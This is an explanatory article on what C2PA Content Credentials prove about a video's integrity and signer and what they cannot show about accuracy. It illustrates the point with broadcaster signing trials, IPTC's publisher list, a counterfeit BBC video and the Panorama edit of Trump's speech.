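# What a cryptographic provenance label proves about a video, and what it cannot show about accuracy

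## How a video is signed, and what a valid signature means

A media file's provenance is the record of who or what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for attaching this record to a file and signing it, so that later tampering can be detected. These signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Cameras, editing programs, news publishers and AI video generators can produce them. A website or app that reads one may show viewers the result in a provenance label, which can be an icon, phrase or panel.

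The label depends on a digital signature, which can show that a file has not changed since it was signed with a particular key. The signature cannot show content accuracy, meaning whether the impression a video gives, with its caption and editing, matches what happened. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports general confusion about the purpose and limits of provenance tools. The standard's vocabulary can add to this confusion. Its glossary (C2PA, 2026) defines "authenticity" as a set of facts about digital content that a cryptographic check can confirm nobody has tampered with, so a staged scene counts as authentic if it is properly signed and not altered afterwards.

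### Where the standard came from

C2PA brought together two earlier projects. The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, worked on recording who made a picture and how they had edited it. Project Origin, led by the BBC and Microsoft, aimed to let viewers confirm that a news video came from the publisher whose logo it carried. Young and colleagues describe how a Microsoft research team under Eric Horvitz, now the company's chief scientific officer, built a prototype for certifying news reports, videos and transcripts on their way to the audience. AgentWiki, an online reference site, dates the coalition to February 2021 and lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founding members. By September 2025, C2PA (2025) counted more than 300 participating organisations and individuals, working under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open technical projects.

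In an explainer for the general public, C2PA states that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". It also explains there that Content Credentials don't establish whether the provenance data itself is true, only whether it belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. In 2025 C2PA repeated the point and added that the system is "not a cure-all for misinformation". In an outside technical review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), published by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon also found that C2PA's designers did not build it to check facts or to check whether the material carrying its records is true.

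### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash is a short number computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a quite different one. C2PA permits three hash functions from the SHA-2 family. The shortest, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. There are 2^256 possible values, roughly 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. So if a video's hash today matches the one recorded last week, the data that went into the two calculations is, for all practical purposes, identical.

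A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the video, compute the new hash and write it over the old one. A digital signature guards against this. The signer, which may be an organisation, a device or a program, has two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it publishes the public key so that anyone can check them. From a message *m* and the private key, the signer computes a signature *s*. Anyone who has *m*, *s* and the public key can run a test that returns yes only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that *m*, so changing even one character of the message makes the test return no. The public key cannot practically be used to make new signatures, so a forger needs the private key. In its security notes, C2PA assumes that attackers do not have the private keys, though they may try to get them, and it does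 not consider attacks by quantum computers.

A public key is a string of digits that doesn't identify its owner, and anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair in a moment. A certificate is a document in which an issuing authority links a public key to a named organisation or product for a fixed period. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, so a checking program can check it like any other signed message. The authority may itself hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a "root" authority. Secure websites have long used the same technical type of certificate.

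A trust list is the list of certificate issuers, or in some systems named publishers, that a checking tool has been set to accept. If the chain above a signer's certificate ends at an issuer on the list, the tool accepts the signer's name. An issuer can also revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires, usually because the signer's key or device is no longer reliable.

### What the signer puts in the file

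Take a 30-second clip of a flooded street, 750 frames at 25 frames a second. A local broadcaster films it and wants to publish it with a Content Credential. Its software builds a manifest, the signed block of data that holds the credential's statements about the file. Each statement is an assertion, such as "captured by a camera" or "cropped". The work goes roughly like this:

1. The software computes a hash of the clip. The manifest will sit inside the same file, so the calculation skips the space set aside for it. The result goes into an assertion of its own, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the manifest to this file and no other.
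2. The software writes the other assertions. C2PA requires every manifest to list the actions that the signer says somebody performed on the file, for example "created", "edited" or "published". Details of the camera, the place and the time are optional.
3. It hashes each assertion and gathers these hashes in a single list, which the standard calls the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the broadcaster's private key, adds the certificate, and writes the finished manifest into the video file.

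A chain of hashes therefore lets one signature cover everything. If someone alters the clip, it no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they update that hash, the hard binding no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature fails.

The software can also send the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs a statement of when the signature existed. A tool can then confirm years later that the signer's certificate was still valid at the time of signing. According to C2PA, a manifest without such a time-stamp stops being valid once the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it.

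For long or streamed videos, the signer may divide the video into blocks, hash each block, and combine the hashes in a tree whose top values go into the manifest. The player can then check each block just before showing it, without waiting for the whole file to download, and can detect blocks that arrive in the wrong order.

A manifest can include statements that the signer does not vouch for. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones, which the signing software received from elsewhere, such as text that a person typed into a form. The standard uses location as an example. Many cameras write GPS coordinates into a file's ordinary metadata, the descriptive data stored beside the picture. If the hash covers those coordinates, nobody can alter them unnoticed, but the signer still has not vouched for them. The signer takes responsibility for the location only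 by copying it into a created assertion. The file passes the same checks whether or not the signer does this.

### What a validator does

A validator is software that checks a manifest's signature, certificate and hash and reports the result. C2PA lists the validation phases in no particular order, but within the signature phase it has the validator examine the certificate first. The logic is easier to follow if we start with the signature.

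The validator uses the public key from the certificate inside the manifest to check the signature against the claim. If the check passes, the matching private key signed this exact claim. Failure means that someone has altered or damaged the claim or the signature, or that the signature never belonged to that claim.

The validator then follows the certificate's chain of issuers upwards and checks whether the top of the chain is on its trust list. It compares the certificate's dates with the time-stamp, or with today's date if there is none, and looks for evidence that the certificate has been revoked. The standard lets a validator skip checking online with the issuer whether the certificate is still good, in which case the validator records that it skipped this check.

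The same unaltered file can have a recognised signer in one tool but not in another, because tools may check against different trust lists. C2PA froze the interim list that preceded its official one on 1 January 2026, but older content remains valid under it. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, validators may continue to honour the interim list but do not have to. A tool may also accept lists from other bodies, or let its user keep a private address book of trusted signers.

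Finally, the validator checks the file itself. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, then recomputes the hash of the video and compares it with the one in the hard binding. If the signer excluded parts of the file other than the manifest's space from the hash, such as some of the metadata, the validator notes this, because the comparison proves nothing about those parts.

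C2PA defines three grades for a manifest's validation results. "Well-Formed" means that the manifest follows the rules of the format. "Valid" adds that the signature checks out, that nobody has changed the manifest since it was signed, that the certificate was in date, and that the validator found no evidence it had been revoked. "Trusted" adds that the certificate's issuer is on an applicable trust list. This last grade describes the issuer and does not assess the video or the signer's honesty.

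### One clip, first altered and then miscaptioned

Suppose the broadcaster's clip of the flooded street is online with its manifest, and every check passes. Someone downloads the clip and repaints a shop sign in one of its 750 frames, so that the street seems to be in another town. This edit completely changes the video's hash. When the validator recomputes the hash, it does not match the one in the hard binding, so the validator rejects the manifest.

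When a validator rejects a video because of a hash mismatch, the mismatch does not show what changed or why. According to C2PA, the validator cannot tell an altered file from one paired with the wrong manifest. The change may also be innocent, since compressing the clip to make it load faster gives it a new hash, though no viewer would notice a difference.

The forger can also sign the altered clip with another key. The hash then matches, because the forger computed it from the altered file, and the signature is valid, but the certificate is no longer the broadcaster's. If the certificate's issuer is on no trust list, the validator reports an untrusted signer. But if the forger used an ordinary editing program whose maker has a recognised certificate, the clip may well be reported as "Trusted", under the program's name instead of the broadcaster's. A viewer has to read that name to notice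 the substitution, because the tick alone doesn't reveal it.

A web page could embed the original clip, unchanged since the broadcaster signed it, above the caption "Dam fails this morning, thousands trapped" and the name of a different town. The flood was real, but it happened three years ago after heavy rain, and no dam was involved. The clip still passes validation because the signature is valid, the certificate leads to an issuer on the trust list, and the hash matches.

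The validation worked correctly, but it could not have caught the caption, which is text on a web page and was never part of the file that the broadcaster hashed. If the manifest holds a time-stamp from three years ago, or an assertion about the place, a viewer who opens the details can still see that they clash with the caption. But viewers have to make that comparison themselves, and they can do so only if the broadcaster included those details and the web page shows them.

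### Five questions about a signed video

The example separates questions that a single label tends to merge.

| Question | What answers it | The miscaptioned clip |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged since signing? | The hash, together with the signature | Yes |
| Which key signed it? | The signature | The key named in the broadcaster's certificate |
| Who holds that key? | The certificate issuer's checks, and the holder's care of the key | The broadcaster, if the issuer did its job |
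| Are the signer's assertions true? | Evidence about the signer, the equipment and the event | Yes in this example, though no check tested it |
| Is the content accurate? | Evidence about the event, the caption and the editing | No |

Cryptography answers the first two questions well, but "unchanged since signing" means unchanged since the most recent signing. When an editor cuts a signed clip and signs the result, the new manifest can include the old one as the record of an "ingredient", but it usually does not include the original footage. C2PA explains that without that footage, nobody can recompute the ingredient's hash. If someone crops a video in a program that does not support the standard and later signs it in one that does, the manifest need not record the crop, and in C2PA's view the new signer has implicitly vouched for it.

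The answer to the third question depends on people as well as cryptography. A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks on the applicant, and issuers check different things for different purposes. In one of C2PA's two examples, a journalists' organisation might keep a trust list of issuers that confirm an applicant is the newspaper or broadcaster it claims to be. In the other, which concerns insurance claims, a company's personnel department might issue certificates to its own staff, and it would not matter if two employees shared a name. A valid signature in either system shows who holds the key, but how useful that is to a stranger depends on what the issuer checked.

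Under the coalition's own trust list, the signer identified by a certificate is often a product. According to C2PA, its approved issuers give signing certificates to cameras, programs and services that have passed an evaluation, and the core standard does not support attributing content to individuals or organisations, in order to protect privacy. Extensions from other groups can add a person's or publisher's name. This is somewhat at odds with the coalition's public explainer, in which a viewer uses a Content Credential to confirm that a video came from a well-known publisher. Both uses exist, but a certificate for a camera model does not show who was holding the camera.

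Attackers can produce false Content Credentials with a signature that passes validation, without breaking any cryptography. C2PA's own security notes describe attackers who steal a signing key, talk an issuer into signing with someone else's credentials, or feed a camera's processor an image that never came through the lens. C2PA also states that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it calls infeasible. That is right about altering a signed manifest without the key, but too strong as a claim about false credentials in general.

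The fourth question is whether what the signer has said is true. A camera with its clock set to the wrong year will sign the wrong year, and the signature will still be valid. C2PA's diagram of its trust model puts the signer, the issuer and the validator inside the model and the consumer outside it. The consumer decides whether the assertions are true, using the signer's identity and any other available evidence.

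A broadcaster with a reputation to lose has reason not to sign falsehoods, so its valid signature should count for something on the fourth question and perhaps on the fifth. C2PA makes much the same argument, that the signature carries trust from a creator to a consumer who already has grounds to trust that creator. Those grounds come from the broadcaster's record of careful reporting and of correcting its mistakes. The signature shows that this particular file is the broadcaster's and not an impostor's. If the viewer has never heard of the signer, a valid signature adds almost nothing. Young and colleagues similarly write that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the consumer trusts the signer.

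The fifth question remains unanswered even when the answers to the other four are all favourable. The miscaptioned clip is unaltered, it was signed with the broadcaster's key, the broadcaster holds that key, and every assertion in the manifest is correct, yet the page misleads its readers. The broadcaster could also have misled them without any false assertion, by choosing the 30 seconds in which the water looked deepest from an hour of footage of a mostly dry town. To detect this, a viewer would need the rest of the recording, film from other people on the street, rainfall records, or a call to somebody who lives there.

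## A broadcaster signs its news video, from camera to web page

In 2025 BBC Research & Development, the broadcaster's engineering department, shot its first video with Content Credentials attached from the moment of filming. *Content Credentials* (Parnall and Halford, 2025) describes the trial, which was part of a joint project of broadcasters and technology firms at IBC, the International Broadcasting Convention. The film was a demonstration, not a report for a bulletin. A few months earlier, Halford had told the journalist Adrian Pennington that the BBC was still only trying the standard out (Pennington, 2025). But the trial covered the stages a news report goes through, and it ran into a problem at a stage where ordinary news video would too.

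### From the camera to the edited film

The team filmed Marc Cieslak, BBC News's AI correspondent, on a pre-release Sony PXW-Z300, which Sony says was the first camcorder to support the C2PA standard for video. The team then used Runway's AI model Aleph to put artificial backgrounds behind real footage and show how easily anyone can now make such pictures.

Parnall and Halford write that a user who checks the credentials can see whether a real camera captured a video, who published it and whether anyone has manipulated it. But the user can detect manipulation this way only if it happened after the latest signing or the editing software recorded it.

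Most news reports combine several clips. Suppose an editor has one clip from the Sony camera, one from an agency that signs its video, and one from a witness's phone with no manifest at all. An editing program that supports the standard links the finished report to its sources roughly like this:

1. It validates the manifests of the first two clips when the editor imports them, and keeps the results.
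2. It copies both manifests into the new file and writes an ingredient assertion for each clip. The assertion holds a reference to the old manifest and a hash of it.
3. It can list the phone clip as an ingredient too, with no manifest behind it.
4. It records the edits, hashes the finished video and signs a new manifest covering all of this.

The European Broadcasting Union report *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a collection of manifests, each giving the file's history at one point in time. If the agency's clip has ingredients of its own, the chain branches.

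Nobody can change the camera's manifest after the edit without detection, because it would no longer match the hash in the ingredient assertion. But without the raw footage, a viewer's validator cannot repeat the first step. It can confirm only that the camera signed a manifest and that the editing program attached this manifest to the report. The viewer has to rely on the program, and on whoever was using it, for the connection between that manifest and the pictures on the screen.

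CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, has signed a film with a full chain of this kind, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The film records a summit that IPTC held in Toronto in April 2026. The crew used a Sony camera that signs video, and the editor used Adobe Premiere, which signed the edit. The film also includes an AI-generated clip signed by Adobe's Firefly. CBC/Radio-Canada then signed the whole film as publisher. The chain correctly validates even though part of the film is synthetic, because the Firefly manifest labels that part as AI-generated. A viewer who looked only for a tick would not learn that the film contains a synthetic clip.

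The BBC trial did not get as far. According to the project's presentation, IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025), the film had Sony's credentials, but version problems prevented the team from carrying them through the rest of the chain.

A year later, the weak point was still between the camera and the web page. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in the ITmedia Japan article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports that Premiere supports the standard but specialised news editing programs do not. A station's asset management systems, video servers and encoders also need to support it. According to Kaptur's trade press report *Content provenance grows up*, older tools strip the metadata when they import a file. Camera makers have moved faster. In *Enhancing content integrity* (2025), Sony announced video signing for more of its cameras. In a later demonstration with the news agency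 Reuters, it preserved the provenance record as files moved into production shortly after filming.

### Why a publisher may remove the chain

Even if the provenance chain survives editing, it may never reach the public. IPTC (2026) advises newsrooms to use "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher removes every existing manifest from the video just before publication and adds a new one containing only what the publisher is willing to attest to.

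IPTC recommends this to protect people, because a source clip's manifest may include the place and exact time of filming, which could identify a witness to someone who wants to harm them. The C2PA standard has a method for redacting such details, but IPTC finds that many tools don't yet implement it well. It quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He prefers that a witness prove their identity to a news organisation, which then signs the material publicly in its own name.

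This is a sensible way to protect a witness, but it weakens the published signature as evidence. If the BBC followed the advice, a viewer could no longer check that one clip came from a signing camera and another from an unknown phone. They would have to trust the BBC's statement that it had examined both, because the signature would prove only that the statement came from the BBC. The journalists who receive the footage would then benefit most from a signing camera. Parnall and Halford also describe the trial as a source of tools for examining material that comes into the newsroom.

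### Signing the version that viewers receive

The file that leaves the editing room is usually too large to send to a phone. At 50 megabits a second, a three-minute report takes up more than a gigabyte, while at 5 megabits a second it takes up about 110 megabytes. Compressing the report changes its hash, so the original manifest no longer matches. Websites also commonly prepare several versions of a video so the player can switch between them as the connection speed changes, and each version needs its own hashes.

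The publisher therefore has to sign again after the last encoding. Partners in the IBC project built an open-source "stamping" tool that does this at publication with the publisher's own certificate. Systems that handle the file afterwards must not alter it. IPTC warns that content management systems and delivery networks probably need special configuration to stop them stripping metadata. It also warns that a publisher whose system makes an image in several sizes must sign every one.

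The publisher cannot sign the video again once someone has copied it to another service. The IBC project tested two ways to recover a lost manifest: a watermark, which is an identifier hidden in the picture, and a fingerprint, which is an identifier computed from the picture's appearance. Either can survive some editing or compression and lead a validator to a stored copy of the manifest. IPTC cautions that both methods rely on statistics, so they sometimes miss a true match or report a false one. This makes them a weaker link between video and manifest than the hash.

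#### Checking a stream piece by piece

A player can check a stream as it arrives because the signer combines the hashes of its segments in a hash tree. For a video in eight segments with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈, the signer joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ produce *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ produce *h*₃₄. The signer repeats this with the new hashes until a single hash remains at the top, and signs it.

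To check segment 3, the player needs the segment and only three other hashes:

- From segment 3 it computes *h*₃, and combines this with the supplied *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
- It combines *h*₃₄ with the supplied *h*₁₂ to get the hash for segments 1 to 4.
- It combines that with the supplied hash for segments 5 to 8, and compares the result with the signed top hash.

If someone has altered segment 3, or put segment 4 in its place, the last comparison fails. Doubling the number of segments adds only one hash to each check. An hour of video has 900 four-second segments, so each check needs at most ten supplied hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. A viewer who joins at the fortieth minute can check the video from there without downloading the rest. They have then checked only the part they watched, which matters if a correction or essential context comes near the end.

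#### Live broadcasts

The hash tree works for a recording because the signer has every segment before computing the top hash. During a live broadcast, the later segments don't exist yet, so the broadcaster has to sign as it goes, segment by segment or in short runs. Each signed record also needs a sequence number or a link to the previous record. Otherwise, a relay could drop or reorder segments without detection. Signing live keeps the signing key in use on networked equipment for the whole broadcast, and a delay in signing delays the pictures.

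In July 2026 IPTC reported that specifications for signing live streams had recently been published, but that nobody was using them in production. Sony and the streaming companies EZDRM and Unified Streaming had demonstrated working prototypes. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, does not need the live-stream specifications because it signs its daily news programme as one complete video file.

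Even a well-made live signature would establish only that the broadcaster's equipment had sent out these segments in this order. An old recording fed into the same equipment would also pass verification, so the signature would not show that the event was live.

### How IPTC ties a publisher's name to a key

A viewer who expects a video to be signed by the BBC still needs a way to know which key is the BBC's. IPTC's Verified News Publishers List provides one. When IPTC (2024) launched the list, a listed publisher signed the whole manifest with its own certificate. C2PA has since restricted that signature to approved hardware and software. A publisher can either submit its own signing tools for approval or use an approved product and add its name in an identity assertion, which it signs separately with a second certificate. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a body outside C2PA, defines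 this assertion.

A video signed by the second route has two signatures, one made with the product's key and one with the publisher's. Kaptur reports that at the Toronto summit, the news industry joined the music, entertainment and advertising industries in a draft statement that the C2PA signature alone was insufficient.

IPTC names eight publishers on its page about the list: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions, Ireland's RTÉ, and the news agencies AFP of France and NTB of Norway. It says more are coming.

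#### What IPTC and the certificate issuers check

An applicant starts by giving its legal name on IPTC's *Verified News Publisher List application form*. It also states that it produces journalism to inform people about current events, and that news makes up at least 5% of its weekly output in at least one medium. A website that publishes 200 qualifying articles a week would need ten news stories to meet this threshold. The applicant certifies both claims itself, though IPTC must approve the application.

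To confirm that the person applying represents the organisation, IPTC's December 2024 credential policy also requires documents showing that this person is a current employee who either belongs to the top governing body or has that body's authorisation. Organisations that IPTC already knows can use a shorter process. The credential lasts a year.

The publisher's certificate comes from a separate company. Under rules last updated in November 2026, IPTC accepts certificates from five issuers (DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo) and some obtained by other routes. An accepted issuer must confirm that the organisation is real and registered, and that the person requesting the certificate is acting for it. IPTC then compares the name on the certificate with the name on the credential. It rejects a common name that another listed organisation already uses. It also rejects a certificate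 that a software vendor uses to sign for several clients, because listing it would make every client a verified publisher.

These are reasonable defences against an impostor who applies under the BBC's name. The written rule on common names covers only identical ones, so someone at IPTC or the issuer would have to notice a near-copy such as "BBC World Reports". Stolen keys are also a risk. IPTC leaves expired certificates on the list so that people can still check old videos, and a revoked certificate may stay there too. IPTC tells validators not to trust a certificate unconditionally just because it is on the list. A validator that checked the list but not whether a certificate had been revoked might keep accepting signatures made with a stolen key.

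#### What they don't check

This process doesn't require anyone to assess whether the applicant's reports are accurate. The form has no questions about how the organisation checks its facts or corrects mistakes, or about who influences its coverage. IPTC itself describes the list as a record of who publishes news, with no judgement on the quality or truth of the content.

IPTC has good reasons not to grade journalism. Its members include news publishers, who would be grading their competitors, and governments would have a reason to lobby over the grades. But people can easily misread "verified news publisher" to mean that the news itself has been verified. The BBC was already on the list in October 2024 when its *Panorama* programme broadcast a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump, and the admission rules could not have prevented that.

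### What a viewer can open

In the BBC's demonstration, a browser plays the film beside a column of information about its origin. A viewer can read this without knowing anything about certificates, and the BBC has researched how audiences respond to such information. Most signed video appears with much less information on the screen. According to IPTC, the public does not see Content Credentials by default. Someone who installs a browser extension sees a small "cr" pin on signed material. LinkedIn shows the pin without an extension, and clicking it displays the tool used and the owner of the signing certificate.

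However, LinkedIn strips the manifest from the image it displays, so a reader cannot check that copy with another validator. They need the publisher's original file, which they can load into IPTC's Origin Verify tool.

With the move to two signatures, software that reads only the manifest's main certificate will show the name of an approved signing product instead of the BBC's. To show the publisher, it has to read the identity assertion and check the assertion's certificate against IPTC's list. In July 2026, Trufo's was the only approved commercial product that IPTC knew of with built-in support for the arrangement IPTC recommends.

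### A counterfeit BBC report

Broadcasters have a particular reason to sign their video, because others can copy their branding. In April 2022 a fake BBC video, with the broadcaster's logo at the start and its watermark in the corner, blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that had killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC that colleagues were horrified but "the only thing we could do was tweet denials".

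Anyone can copy a logo in a video because it is part of the picture, but making a BBC signature requires the BBC's private key. A forger can still release a fake video with no manifest. A validator would then report that it found no Content Credential, as it would for millions of genuine videos.

How much a viewer can conclude from a missing label depends on how often genuine reports have one. Let *p* be the share of genuine BBC clips on some service that still show a valid label, and assume that fakes never do. For a viewer who began by thinking a clip equally likely to be genuine or fake, the chance that it is fake, given that it has no label, is

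1 / (2 − *p*).

If the BBC signs little, or the service strips most of what it signs, so that *p* is 2%, the missing label raises the chance of a fake only from 50% to 50.5%. If *p* is 95%, the chance rises to about 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same signature could be anywhere from almost useless to powerful against counterfeits, depending on *p*. The calculation also assumes that the viewer knows BBC clips on this service normally have a label and notices that this one doesn't. A missing label would not have alerted someone who had never heard of Content Credentials to the 2022 fake.

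IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That inference is fair if the publisher signs everything and the service preserves its signatures. As a general rule, it would wrongly cast doubt on unsigned footage from a witness with an old phone, which may be the only record of an attack. It would also cast doubt on genuine BBC reports that lost their metadata when someone re-encoded them before sharing.

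The signature is more useful for proving what the BBC did publish. If a forger changes the words in a real report, the BBC can produce the signed and time-stamped original for anyone to compare. It has no original to produce for a report that somebody invented, as in 2022, and its signed videos don't prove that it never published an unsigned one. The BBC's denial would carry more weight if it had publicly committed to signing all its video and had kept to that, but people would still have to trust the denial.

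Platforms and fact-checkers could use the signatures more easily than the public could. A platform might look for videos that show a BBC logo but have no BBC signature, and flag them for human review. This search would also catch many harmless clips, such as recordings of a television screen or extracts in somebody's commentary, so a missing signature could only be a reason to look closer. Flagging videos this way would still help against a campaign that produces fakes faster than a newsroom can deny them one at a time.

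### Ukraine's public broadcaster in Tokyo

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, spoke about its experience at the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. The host, the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU), listed two speakers from Suspilne: Dmytro Khilchenko, the board member responsible for production and technology, and Kyrylo Iesin, who leads its digital products team. According to IPTC's brief summary, the broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism. Kodera's article presents Suspilne's story as one about the real aim of the disinformation it faced in wartime and the decision it took in response. Kodera also concludes from the summit that people had expected signatures to help expose fakes, but the practical problem is now how to sign what is real, because AI can produce footage with no visible flaws.

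Suspilne Ukraine gave reasons of this kind when it launched its system. It wants to protect its production teams' work and to help audiences quickly tell its original material from synthetic content, at a time when manipulated content is used as disinformation in the war. The system began as a trial version for photographs, with audio and video to follow. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two C2PA-compatible cameras, BBC Research & Development supported the project, and SSL.com provided the certificates for free. Readers of Suspilne's website can click a "cr" mark to see where a picture came from.

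Those readers already know they are on Suspilne's website. A counterfeit with Suspilne's logo is more likely to reach people on other services, where the mark may not appear even on genuine pictures. Signing still gives the broadcaster a record that other newsrooms can check and that services can display if they choose.

Kyrylo Taran, a developer on the project, said that users should not need to understand cryptography "to know whether an image can be trusted". This is a reasonable aim for the design of a web page, but the mark cannot show whether an image can be trusted. Readers who regard Suspilne as a mouthpiece for one side in the war can use the mark to confirm that a picture is Suspilne's, but that gives them no more reason to believe the picture.

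## Genuine footage that misled viewers

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs series *Panorama* broadcast an hour-long documentary called *Trump: A Second Chance?* An outside production company had made it, according to Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025). Twelve seconds of the film came from the speech Donald Trump gave in Washington on 6 January 2021, shortly before rioters stormed the Capitol. Trump had spoken every word in the clip, but the film joined passages from separate parts of his speech.

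### What the programme joined

Trump later sued the BBC, and a summary of the case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump v. British Broadcasting Corporation*, gives the original passages as his complaint sets them out:

- At 12:12 p.m. Trump told the crowd "we're going to walk down and I'll be there with you".
- A few sentences later he said they would walk to the Capitol and "cheer on our brave senators".
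- At 1:07 p.m., while complaining about the election result, he said "we fight like hell".

*Panorama* joined separate parts of Trump's speech into one statement. He seemed to say that he would walk down to the Capitol with the crowd and that they would fight like hell. According to the complaint, those two remarks were 55 minutes apart. The programme left out his mention of the senators. Michigan Public reports that critics objected especially to the omission of a passage in which he called for peaceful protest.

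According to the same transcript, the sequence contains a second, smaller splice. In the speech, "I'll be there with you" came before the mention of the Capitol, but the programme put it after. Both remarks come from the same passage, and swapping them leaves their meaning much the same. The other splice connects remarks separated by most of the speech and makes a walk to cheer on politicians sound like a walk to a fight.

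The BBC had made a similar edit in 2022, according to BBC News' *BBC apologises to Trump over Panorama edit but refuses to pay compensation*. Its programme *Newsnight* kept the words about cheering on the senators but ran them straight into "we fight". The presenter, Kirsty Wark, then said "and fight they did" over pictures of the riot. Mick Mulvaney, a former chief of staff to Trump and a guest that night, objected on air that the video had "spliced together" the speech. *Newsnight* cut less of the first passage than *Panorama* did, but the presenter's line and the riot pictures strengthened the false connection.

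### What the BBC conceded, and the lawsuit

The *Panorama* edit became a scandal in November 2025, when the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. The BBC then accepted that its edit had "unintentionally created the impression" of a single continuous section of the speech, and that viewers could wrongly conclude that Trump had made "a direct call for violent action". It apologised and promised not to show the programme again, but refused to pay compensation. RTÉ reported that the BBC had taken the episode off its website.

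The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, called the edit an "error of judgement" in a letter to a parliamentary committee, reproduced in BBC News' *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*. He wrote that BBC News had explained internally that the edit was meant to convey the message of the speech, so that viewers could understand how Trump's supporters had received it. Members of the standards committee had voiced concern about the edit in January and May 2025 but did not pursue it, partly because few viewers had complained. More than 500 complained after the memo came out.

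Tim Davie, the BBC's director-general, and Deborah Turness, its head of news, resigned on 9 November 2025. AFP's *BBC gets new chief* (2026) reports that the BBC appointed Matt Brittin, a former Google executive, to succeed Davie from 18 May 2026.

Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida in December 2025. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether the BBC defamed him. On 10 November, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed without ruling on its merits, and dismissed a second claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). The trial is set for 3 May 2027 (Sanders, *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*, 2026). Trump must answer questions under oath from the BBC's lawyers by 22 January 2027 (Reed, *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers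 for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, 2026), and the judge has called both sides to a hearing on 15 December to set the date for this questioning.

The two sides agree that the BBC edited the speech but disagree about what kind of edit it was. The BBC says it routinely condensed a 70-minute speech into 12 seconds, without malice, in a programme that also gave time to Trump's supporters. Kuntz was not persuaded, and wrote that the BBC was "creating something different than what was stated in the speech". He thought that, given the time between the two statements, the BBC plausibly knew or should have known that the result could not be truthful. The BBC also argues that the programme did Trump no harm, since he won the election a week later.

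### If the BBC had signed the programme

The following is a thought experiment in which the BBC signed the finished episode of *Panorama* on the evening it went out. There is no sign that the BBC attached a Content Credential to the programme, and in 2025 it was still only trying out the standard. But the scenario is easy to imagine, because the BBC was already on IPTC's list of verified news publishers when the episode aired.

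The signature would have been valid. A validator would find that the file had not changed since signing and that the signature was made with the BBC's key. Because the BBC did hold that key, a viewer would be right to conclude that the BBC had published the film, but wrong to conclude that the BBC had cut it, since an outside company made it. If the manifest listed the actions "edited" and "published", both entries would be true. The first four of the five questions about a signed video would therefore have favourable answers. The fifth, whether the content is accurate, would not, as the BBC itself has conceded.

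Unlike the false caption in the earlier example of the flooded street, *Panorama*'s falsehood would have been inside the signed file. The hash would have covered the misleading edit along with everything else, so restoring the missing words would have broken the signature. After the retraction, the BBC could take the episode off its website, but copies already downloaded would still pass validation.

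That durability has some value, because a quietly corrected version could not pass as the original. Nobody needs the proof here, since the BBC admits what it broadcast.

A signed record might have been more useful against another accusation. In March 2026 Trump told reporters that the BBC had put words in his mouth and that "it was AI-generated". Payne (2026), in *BBC Did NOT Use AI To Fabricate Trump's Jan. 6, 2021, Remarks*, a Lead Stories fact-check, found that Trump's lawsuit never mentions AI. In it, he accuses the BBC of stringing together two genuine comments. Provenance is well suited to testing the AI claim, because that claim concerns where the sounds and pictures came from. If the manifest had traced the sequence back to footage signed by somebody other than the BBC, it would have been good evidence that no AI model had made Trump's words. With only the BBC's signature, a sceptic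 would have had to trust the BBC. Recordings of the speech were public, however, so anyone could hear Trump say both things.

### What an edit history could have recorded

C2PA lets a signer describe edits briefly or at length. For the twelve seconds of Trump's speech, the record might have held any of these:

| What the record contains | What a viewer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Edited" | Somebody edited the programme, as somebody edits every programme |
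| "Clips joined", with the position of each join | Trump's statement was not continuous |
| The same, with each clip's time in the original speech | The two halves of the statement came 55 minutes apart |
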